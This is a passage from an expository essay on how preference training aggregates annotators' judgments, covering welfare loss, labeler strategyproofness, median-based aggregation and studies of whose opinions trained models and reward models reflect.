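Suppose R makes up 98% of the comparison pool, so P and Q are mostly compared with R. Both usually lose, but Q wins 5.9% of the time and P wins 5.1%. Standard training therefore scores Q above P, although P would beat Q about 70% of the time. This error would be harmless if the trained model could answer R, but the KL limit prevents that when the starting model almost never writes R. Training then shifts probability from P to Q, and average utility ends up near 0.05 when 0.21 was possible.

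The loss in such cases can grow exponentially with precision. It has no upper limit if developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently, for example because they select particular pairings. The exponential result requires the comparison pool to differ greatly from what the starting model writes, as could happen when a developer reuses comparisons of another model's responses. When the pool matches the starting model's responses, Gölz and colleagues know of no case where the loss grows exponentially, but they haven't proved an upper limit.

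### How a worst case bears on ordinary data

Nash learning reaches the 2.34 bound, a 57% loss of average utility, only when the strong and mild groups in the population balance almost perfectly. Gölz and colleagues also assumed the 99% for illustration rather than estimating it from annotators.

The ratio also depends on where the scale's zero is. If everyone in the first example valued both responses 1 point higher, the averages would be 1.187 and 1.081. Choosing Q would still lower the average by 0.106 points, but the ratio would drop from 2.3 to 1.1. I would therefore use distortion to compare rules and find weak points, not to estimate harm. Auditors should check whether the comparison pool resembles the starting model's output.

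Welfare can also be lost when all annotators agree. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat prompts as voters and a model's methods of answering as candidates. Suppose a quick method gives slightly better answers on two-thirds of prompts, while a careful method that includes checking the work gives much better answers on the rest. If the model can't distinguish the prompts, the quick method wins comparisons two to one, even though the careful one gives better answers on average. They prove that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is some objective for which even unlimited, error-free comparisons lead to a large loss. In the worst case, the factor by which welfare falls grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of methods. They suggest that this is one reason preference training has been less successful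 at teaching reasoning than instruction following.

### When exaggeration works

A rule is *strategyproof* if no contributor can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. Borda is not strategyproof, as the running example shows. B wins there, but Ana's favorite is A. If she falsely answers that C is better than B, B's Borda score drops from 0.65 to 0.35, C's rises to 0.55, and A wins with 0.60. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that every strategyproof rule that always returns a single winner, and can return at least three different ones, makes one voter a dictator.

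Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that fitting each labeler's preferences separately and then averaging them doesn't solve the problem. In a variation on their example, one labeler values only accuracy and another values only warmth:

| Response | Accuracy | Warmth | Total value, honest answers | Total value, first labeler exaggerates threefold |
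|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Q | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

If the labelers answer honestly, the developer chooses P, which is worth 0.5 to the first labeler. If that labeler answers as if accuracy mattered three times as much, the developer chooses Q, which is worth 0.75 to them. To exaggerate, a labeler only has to be unusually consistent. When one response is one point more accurate than the other, a labeler who would honestly pick it 73% of the time has to pick it 95% of the time.

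In the paper's version, the labeler pretends to dislike warmth, with the same result. A labeler can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF with a similar misreport, because it gives more weight to labelers who seem badly served. Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one labeler destroys nearly all of the group's average welfare by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody but accompanies the labeler's preferred response.

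### Taking the median

Their remedy, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) for each labeler, which is the set of coefficients that best explains that labeler's comparisons. It draws a confidence region around each estimate. For every feature, it then takes the median coefficient across labelers, considering all the values that the confidence regions allow. Finally, it chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value, which is the policy's value under the least favorable of those medians.

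A median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three labelers' coefficients for length are −1, 0.2 and 0.5, the median is 0.2. If the third labeler claims 50 instead of 0.5, the median stays at 0.2, but the average rises from −0.1 to 16.4.

If the method knew everyone's reported coefficients exactly, it would be strategyproof. With estimated coefficients, labeler i can still gain a little, but with probability at least 1 − δ the gain is no more than

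constant × κ(i) × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, k the number of labelers and n the number of comparisons each of them makes. κ(i) is smaller when labeler i's comparisons cover more of the behaviors that the model could adopt. Four times as many comparisons per labeler halve the limit.

The guarantee assumes that the model can adjust each feature independently. The best policy then depends only on whether each median is positive or negative, and a labeler who misreports can only flip a sign in the direction they don't want. But real features often conflict, as when a response can't be as short as possible and also cover every detail. Labelers might then gain by misreporting their preference about one feature to influence another.

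As the number of labelers k increases, one part of the method's welfare loss shrinks as √(d/k) and another grows as k√(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons each labeler makes. With ten times as many labelers, each would need to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing. The Community Alignment annotators whom Wojtowicz and colleagues studied made about 57 comparisons each.

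The proof also requires the median to approach the average as labelers are added, which happens in a symmetric population but not in a skewed one. In the earlier example where 70% of people gain 1 and 30% lose 10, the median stays positive and the average negative, no matter how many people take part. Using the median limits the influence of people who exaggerate, but it also limits the influence of people who honestly report that they have a lot at stake.

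Complete protection against manipulation can sacrifice even more welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method with k labelers can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable welfare. Suppose ten people each have a different favorite, and all ten like the same compromise almost as much. If one of them dictates the choice, only that person gets their favorite, while the compromise would nearly satisfy all ten.

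### When honest answers are best under pooled training

Wojtowicz and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that pooled training is strategyproof if labelers always choose the response they prefer. This follows from the random-labeler result, under which each labeler's welfare is the same as in a lottery among labelers. A false answer only makes the lottery more likely to pick the response that the labeler likes less.

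Ana's false answers show how the two results are compatible. In the earlier calculation, with answers sampled at β = 1, she averaged 3.7 points per round of three pairs when she answered honestly. Falsely reporting that she prefers C to B lowers her average to 3.1, because the model then answers C more often when the choice is between B and C. But the same false answers help her if training optimizes for a single winner among all three responses, because lowering B's standing then lets A win.

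The results also differ in what labelers can misreport. Kleine Buening and colleagues let them exaggerate the strength of a preference. In the limit that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, every choice is already certain, so a labeler can misreport only which response they prefer. Away from that limit, their analysis shows that a labeler always benefits from exaggerating more, so the best strategy is to choose the preferred response every time, even when nearly indifferent. This manipulation seems fairly harmless, though it gives people who hide their doubts more influence than people who express them.

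The result also depends on the same conditions as the random-labeler result, including a choice between only two responses. Finished models usually choose among many responses, so Ana's successful misreport is probably the better guide to labelers' incentives.

### What a random dictatorship can lose

Random dictatorship is strategyproof because the selected person gets their choice and so has no reason to misstate it. But it ignores how much everyone else has at stake. Suppose half of the population gains 1 point if the model answers P, and the other half gains 10 if it answers Q. Always answering Q is best on average. Random dictatorship gives each answer half the time, as a coin flip would, so it achieves none of the possible gain over chance. If the group that prefers P made up 90% of the population, always answering Q would still be slightly better on average than always answering P,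 and random dictatorship would do worse than a coin flip because it would answer P 90% of the time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every random dictatorship has this weakness. Whatever the lottery's weights, some population will make it deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the achievable gain, unless only one person's welfare counts. They measure welfare relative to coin flips, so one group's losses can cancel another's gains. If they measured it from zero, as Gölz and colleagues do, the even split above would have a ratio of only 1.8.

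They also calculated the loss for an equal-weight random dictatorship on preferences fitted to real choices. The table also gives the typical gap between the majority's and minority's shares of people, which is 100 points when everyone agrees and 0 when they split evenly.

| Choices about | Gap between majority and minority | Share of achievable welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley problems (Moral Machine) | 41 points | 41.8% |
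| Charitable food distribution | 52 points | 31% |
| Language-model responses (Community Alignment) | 60 points | 26% |
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% |

None of these losses is close to total, and they are smaller where people agree more, though four datasets are too few to establish a general rule. Still, a quarter of the achievable welfare on language-model responses is a lot to give up for resistance to misreporting, unless a developer has reason to expect misreporting.

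### More data and more accounts

Both papers' guarantees take each labeler's share of the data as given. Kleine Buening and colleagues assign everyone a fixed set of comparisons, and Wojtowicz and colleagues require weights that don't depend on what people report. When weight comes from volume, a person can influence the result by contributing more, and no rule weighted by volume can prevent this. Ana could give about 100 additional honest answers and get A chosen.

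Giving each annotator equal weight removes the benefit of submitting extra comparisons but creates a benefit from opening extra accounts. In the equal-weight version of the running example, A would win if three more annotators with Ana's ranking joined, whether they were three new people or one person using three extra accounts. A median is harder to move, but anyone who controls more than half of the accounts controls it completely. Under random dictatorship, each extra account gives its owner another chance of being selected.

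The defenses therefore have to come from outside the voting rule. Developers can assign comparisons instead of letting people choose how many to make, cap each person's total, and verify that each account belongs to a different person. Projects that recruit volunteers openly and reward them for volume are the most exposed. An organization that supplies data can also gain weight by delivering more of it, if its weight depends on the size of its dataset.

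Reliability weights create another incentive to answer strategically. If annotators gain weight by agreeing with the majority, an annotator could give conventional answers on most prompts to gain influence over the few they care about. A developer can prevent this by setting the weights before seeing any answers, but would then have to give up most reliability weighting.

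## Finding whose preferences the trained model reflects

Researchers can use a pipeline's weights and voting rules to predict whose preferences training should favor. They check the prediction by comparing the trained model's answers with those of different groups of people.

A model can match a group's preferences even if that group had little weight in training. In the running example, a starting model that already favored A still mostly answered A after training at β = 1, although the annotators' vote went to B. An auditor who saw only the finished model might wrongly attribute its answers to Ana's preferences.

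### Comparing answers with opinion surveys

The usual method is to ask the model a question from an opinion survey, with the same answer options that people had. Researchers then compare the model's probability for each option with the share of a group that chose it:

match = average over questions of [1 − distance(model, group) / largest possible distance]

For ordered options, the distance is usually the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If 60% of a group says yes and the model says yes with 90% probability, the match is 0.7.

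In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models with 60 groups of Americans in this way, using Pew Research Center surveys. Models trained only to predict text gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The answers of OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthier people. Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to other countries and found that a model's default answers most resembled those of people in the United States and parts of Europe and South America.

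Later work found that the result depends heavily on the prompt. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four recent models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, across 13 combinations of language and country. The table shows how many points closer to the local population each prompt moved the model, compared with asking in English without naming a country. The largest possible distance is 100 points.

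| Model | Local language only | User is from the country | Model plays a person from the country | Model predicts a person from the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −3.4 | −0.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

Models can often identify what people in a country think without giving that answer themselves. The Gemini figures leave out many questions that the model refused to answer or hedged on, including 21% of the questions in the last column.

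The models started 31 to 37 points away from the local populations, but they may still have agreed with most people. Wedgwood and colleagues recorded one answer per question and compared it with the answers of a whole population. If 60% of people say yes, a model that says yes is still 40 points away from them. A low match can therefore result from a model consistently picking one side, even if it is the majority's side.

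Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, asked nine open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, to answer as people from 59 countries. The models imitated people from richer countries more accurately than people from countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For example, about 60% of Americans and over 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, but GLM-4-9B predicted around 40% for both. The study tested what models know about a population, so it is weak evidence of whose views they express by default.

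The language of the prompt also affects which preferences a model expresses. When Qwen2.5-72B had to answer as a Jordanian in English, it chose freedom over security with certainty. In Arabic, it chose security with a probability of 79%, close to the 90% of Jordanians who do. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that, across 16 languages and 14 topics, the prompt's language shifts what 11 models treat as the politically neutral position. Languages with similar shifts did not match the usual cultural blocs neatly, so the language of a prompt is a poor proxy for a culture.

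Surveys are good for measuring how far preference training moves a model's answers, as long as researchers ask the same questions in the same way before and after. A single survey of the finished model can't separate the effect of preference training from the effects of everything that came before it.

### Scoring survey answers with a reward model

Testing the reward model gets closer to the vote itself. It also avoids refusals, because a reward model will score any answer. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models 493 Pew questions, paired each question with every possible answer, and turned the scores into probabilities:

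P(answer) = e^(score of that answer) / sum over all answers of e^(score)

Elle then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 American groups, and ran a similar test on PRISM.

How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, with scores on PRISM ranging from 0.73 to 0.93. But on the Pew questions, the seven models ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and close to zero for citizens and non-citizens (0.05).

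The best-matched groups were people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 and those who chose "Other" as their political party also ranked high. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. This is almost the reverse of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's tuned models.

Part of the result may come from the method. If a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, the formula spreads the probability almost evenly across them. On a yes-or-no question, an even split has a similarity of 0.95 to a group that divides 55 to 45, but only 0.60 to one that divides 90 to 10. More divided groups would therefore look better represented, even if the reward model scored every answer equally. That could explain why people with extreme views ranked low and why seven models produced similar rankings.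 Comparing the results with those of a dummy model that scores every answer equally would test this.

The size of the score gaps also affects the overall match. A gap of 0.4 between yes and no gives yes a probability of 60%, while a gap of 4 gives it 98%, although the preferred answer is the same. With a KL penalty, the gaps determine how far training moves the probabilities, so reward models with the same rankings can lead to different trained models, contrary to what Elle argues.

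Elle also tried to steer the reward models towards particular groups by adding to the prompt a short description of a person, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with the person's answer. Most models matched the target group better without any of these additions. Developers therefore can't rely on describing a group in the prompt to make a reward model represent it, at least with these models from 2024 and earlier.

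### Comparing labels with annotators' labels

Researchers can also have a model label texts that people have already labeled, and check whose labels the model's are closest to. This method is useful for testing AI judges, whose labels may replace human annotators' labels. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested two Llama and two Qwen models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets: 627 tweets rated for hate speech, 2,094 YouTube comments for unacceptability, 4,554 online comments for offensiveness, and 39,461 tweets for violence.

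Their method starts with the *non-conformity score*, which measures how unusual a label is given the model's probabilities. They summarize each annotator by the quartiles of these scores over everything the annotator labeled. They summarize the model the same way, using only its *ghost predictions*, which are labels that no human annotator chose. This summary is the "ghost annotator". They then find the quarter of annotators most similar to it and calculate what share of each demographic group falls in that quarter. If the groups did not differ, each share would be about 25%.

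All four models were less certain about texts that annotators disagreed about. But the larger models tended to be more confident than the smaller ones when they gave a label that no human had chosen. A developer who sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers could therefore miss some of the labels that most need review.

Only the dataset on offensiveness had enough demographic balance to compare groups. Lai and colleagues built ghost annotators from all four datasets, but always compared them with the annotators of this one. Two of the ten groups stood out:

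| Source of the ghost annotator | Men aged 18–30 from sub-Saharan Africa | Women aged 30–50 from Oceania |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness data, Llama 1B | 13.0% | 33.1% |
| Offensiveness data, Llama 8B | 27.2% | 35.3% |
| Offensiveness data, Qwen 1.5B | 24.3% | 28.6% |
| Offensiveness data, Qwen 7B | 17.8% | 29.3% |
| Other three datasets, all models | 21.3–21.7% | 28.4–29.1% |

Lai and colleagues conclude that the models consistently diverge from young sub-Saharan African men, and suggest that biased pretraining data is the cause. The evidence for a consistent pattern is weak. On the offensiveness data, where the model and the annotators labeled the same texts, Llama 8B was closer to these men than to most other groups.

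The near-identical figures in the last row also look like a product of the calculation. The group has 169 members, so its share could be 36/169 (21.3%) or 37/169 (21.9%), but nothing in between. The published values in between fit fractions of 676, which is four times 169, so the researchers seem to have pooled the annotators' scores from all four models. Pooling would largely explain why the models agree. With 169 people, a share of 21.5% is also only about one standard error below 25%. The 13% for Llama 1B is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from one small model on one dataset.

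Any comparison of this kind assumes that demographics are related to labels. According to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), an earlier study concluded that demographics couldn't explain toxicity labels, but the paper's own analysis of the same data reached a different conclusion. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) suggests a partial explanation: demographic information helps more in predicting the average judgments of groups and populations than in predicting those of individuals. A model can therefore match a group's average judgment but predict its individual members' judgments poorly.

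### Do models resemble their annotators?

If annotators' weight determines a model's leanings, the model should resemble the people who labeled its data. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups OpenAI's tuned models matched best were similar to InstructGPT's labelers, many of whom were young and had college degrees.

Little information is available about other annotator pools. About two-thirds of the select workers in Anthropic's 2022 survey were white. OpenAssistant surveyed its volunteers and received 270 responses, about 2% of the number who contributed. Roughly nine in ten respondents were male, and the median age was 26. PRISM is much better documented and drew participants from 75 countries.

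These figures count each worker once, regardless of how many comparisons they made. When a few workers supply most of the data, as they once did at Anthropic, a survey of the whole pool may describe a very different group from the one whose preferences mostly shaped the model. To link demographics to the model's leanings, an auditor needs the demographics weighted by each person's share of the comparisons.

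Elle's seven reward models allow a rough check of whether annotators shape a model's leanings. Three came from OpenAssistant, and two others, Starling and UltraRM, learned from AI feedback. If the source of feedback had a strong effect, these models should have ranked demographic groups quite differently, but their rankings were broadly similar. This counts against a simple link between annotators and leanings, unless the flattening effect hid the differences.

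### What the reward model inherits

Reward models usually start as copies of a language model, so they may inherit its values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by having reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

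In a test of ten leading reward models on 54 questions, those built on Llama gave higher scores to words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". The underlying language models differed in the same way, even before instruction tuning.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases, using the same comparisons, settings and Bradley-Terry loss. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed early and then stayed roughly constant for the last two-thirds of training. They needed about 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it, and even that many did not close the gap between either model and a third built on Alibaba's Qwen.

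In the idealized theory, the loss has a single minimum, so the starting point can't affect the result. But real preference data don't directly cover most questions, and the base model probably determines the result for those. The starting model can therefore affect the outcome in a third way, besides generating the responses people compare and multiplying the final probabilities. The experiment used small models and one-word answers, but it isolates this effect well, because the rewards differed even though the votes and the loss were the same.

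### What fine-tuning settles before the vote

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how a model's positions change during fine-tuning on example answers and then during preference training. They asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Fine-tuning had a large effect that depended on the examples used. Fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, raised it by only one point but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The people or models that write such examples cast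 no votes, but they can influence a model's stance more than the annotators who later compare its responses.

Preference training on two standard datasets usually changed the answers much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, but with one algorithm, SimPO, support on climate change rose by 27 points. They say the changes were generally small because the preferred and rejected responses usually take the same position and differ in style. However much weight annotators have, they can't change a model's position by choosing between two responses that take the same position.

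To test this explanation, the researchers generated supportive and opposing responses to 9,453 prompts. They trained models with the supportive responses labeled as preferred, then again with every label reversed. DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points when the labels favored it, but only partly shifted the model towards opposition when the labels were reversed. With PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model, support changed by at most two points in either direction. A weaker KL penalty allowed larger changes. The effect of reversing the labels therefore depends on the algorithm and its settings.

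### Written guidelines

Guidelines can give a model a leaning that looks like it came from the annotators' opinions. If a company tells annotators to prefer neutral answers to political questions, the trained model will resemble people without strong views, whatever the annotators believe. The Collective Constitutional AI experiment isolated this effect by changing only the constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution matched every US political group slightly less well than the other model did, probably because it declined more political questions. Anyone relying only on an opinion survey would have mistaken this for worse representation.

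### Retraining with different contributors

The most direct way to find out how contributors affect a model is to change the contributors and retrain it. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts. They used DPO to train seven models on ratings from contrasting groups, with equal numbers of ratings from each group.

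Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by about 4.9 points, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by about 4.6. These differences are averages across the seven models.

It is less clear which models served which group better. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, and its scores for emotional awareness may be closer to those white liberals would give. Black and conservative participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than white and liberal participants did, so the groups may have had different standards. A fairer test would have people from each group judge both models' answers.

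The same study also varied how to combine the ratings. Training on the average rating of each response lowered toxicity by 0.229, compared with 0.158 for the majority rating. The raters and responses were the same, so the difference came from the combination rule. However, a less toxic model isn't necessarily more representative.

Jian and colleagues compared human with AI contributors by training five models on either Anthropic's human-labeled comparisons or a GPT-labeled version of the same dataset. The human labels usually damaged the models' ability to imitate people from different countries less than the GPT labels did, but neither version consistently improved it.

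These experiments change different parts of the pipeline:

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Base of the reward model | Comparisons, loss and settings | Different values, with a gap that shrinks as data grow |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Fine-tuning examples | Base model | Neutrality on immigration up 38 points or 1 point |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Direction of every label | Prompts and responses | Large effect with DPO, almost none with PPO |
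| Collective Constitutional AI | Written principles | Rest of the training | Less social bias, lower match with political groups |
| Wedgwood and colleagues | Framing of the survey question | Model and question | Match changes by up to 7.5 points |
| Jian and colleagues | Human or GPT labels | Base model and training method | Human labels usually preserve accuracy better |
| Ali and colleagues | Group that supplied the ratings | Number of ratings | Differences of 3.5 to 4.9 points |
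| Ali and colleagues | Average or majority rating | Raters and responses | Toxicity down 0.229 or 0.158 |

None of these studies changes only how much each contributor counts while keeping the contributors and comparisons the same. The quota-panel experiment on PRISM came closer, but its soft panel changed two weightings at once. The welfare calculations on Community Alignment used fitted preferences and did not retrain a language model.

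A controlled test would train the same starting model on the same comparisons under different group weights, repeating each run with several random seeds. The average effect could be hard to detect. In Ali and colleagues' study, replacing one group entirely moved the scores by at most about 5 points, so shifting a tenth of the weight might move them by half a point. To detect a half-point change reliably on a yes-or-no measure near 50%, researchers would need about 157,000 judged answers from each model.

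They could learn more from prompts where contributors nearly tie. In the running example, moving 100 comparisons from Ben to Ana raised the share of A answers by about 50 percentage points at β = 5. A few dozen answers from each model would be enough to detect a change that large.
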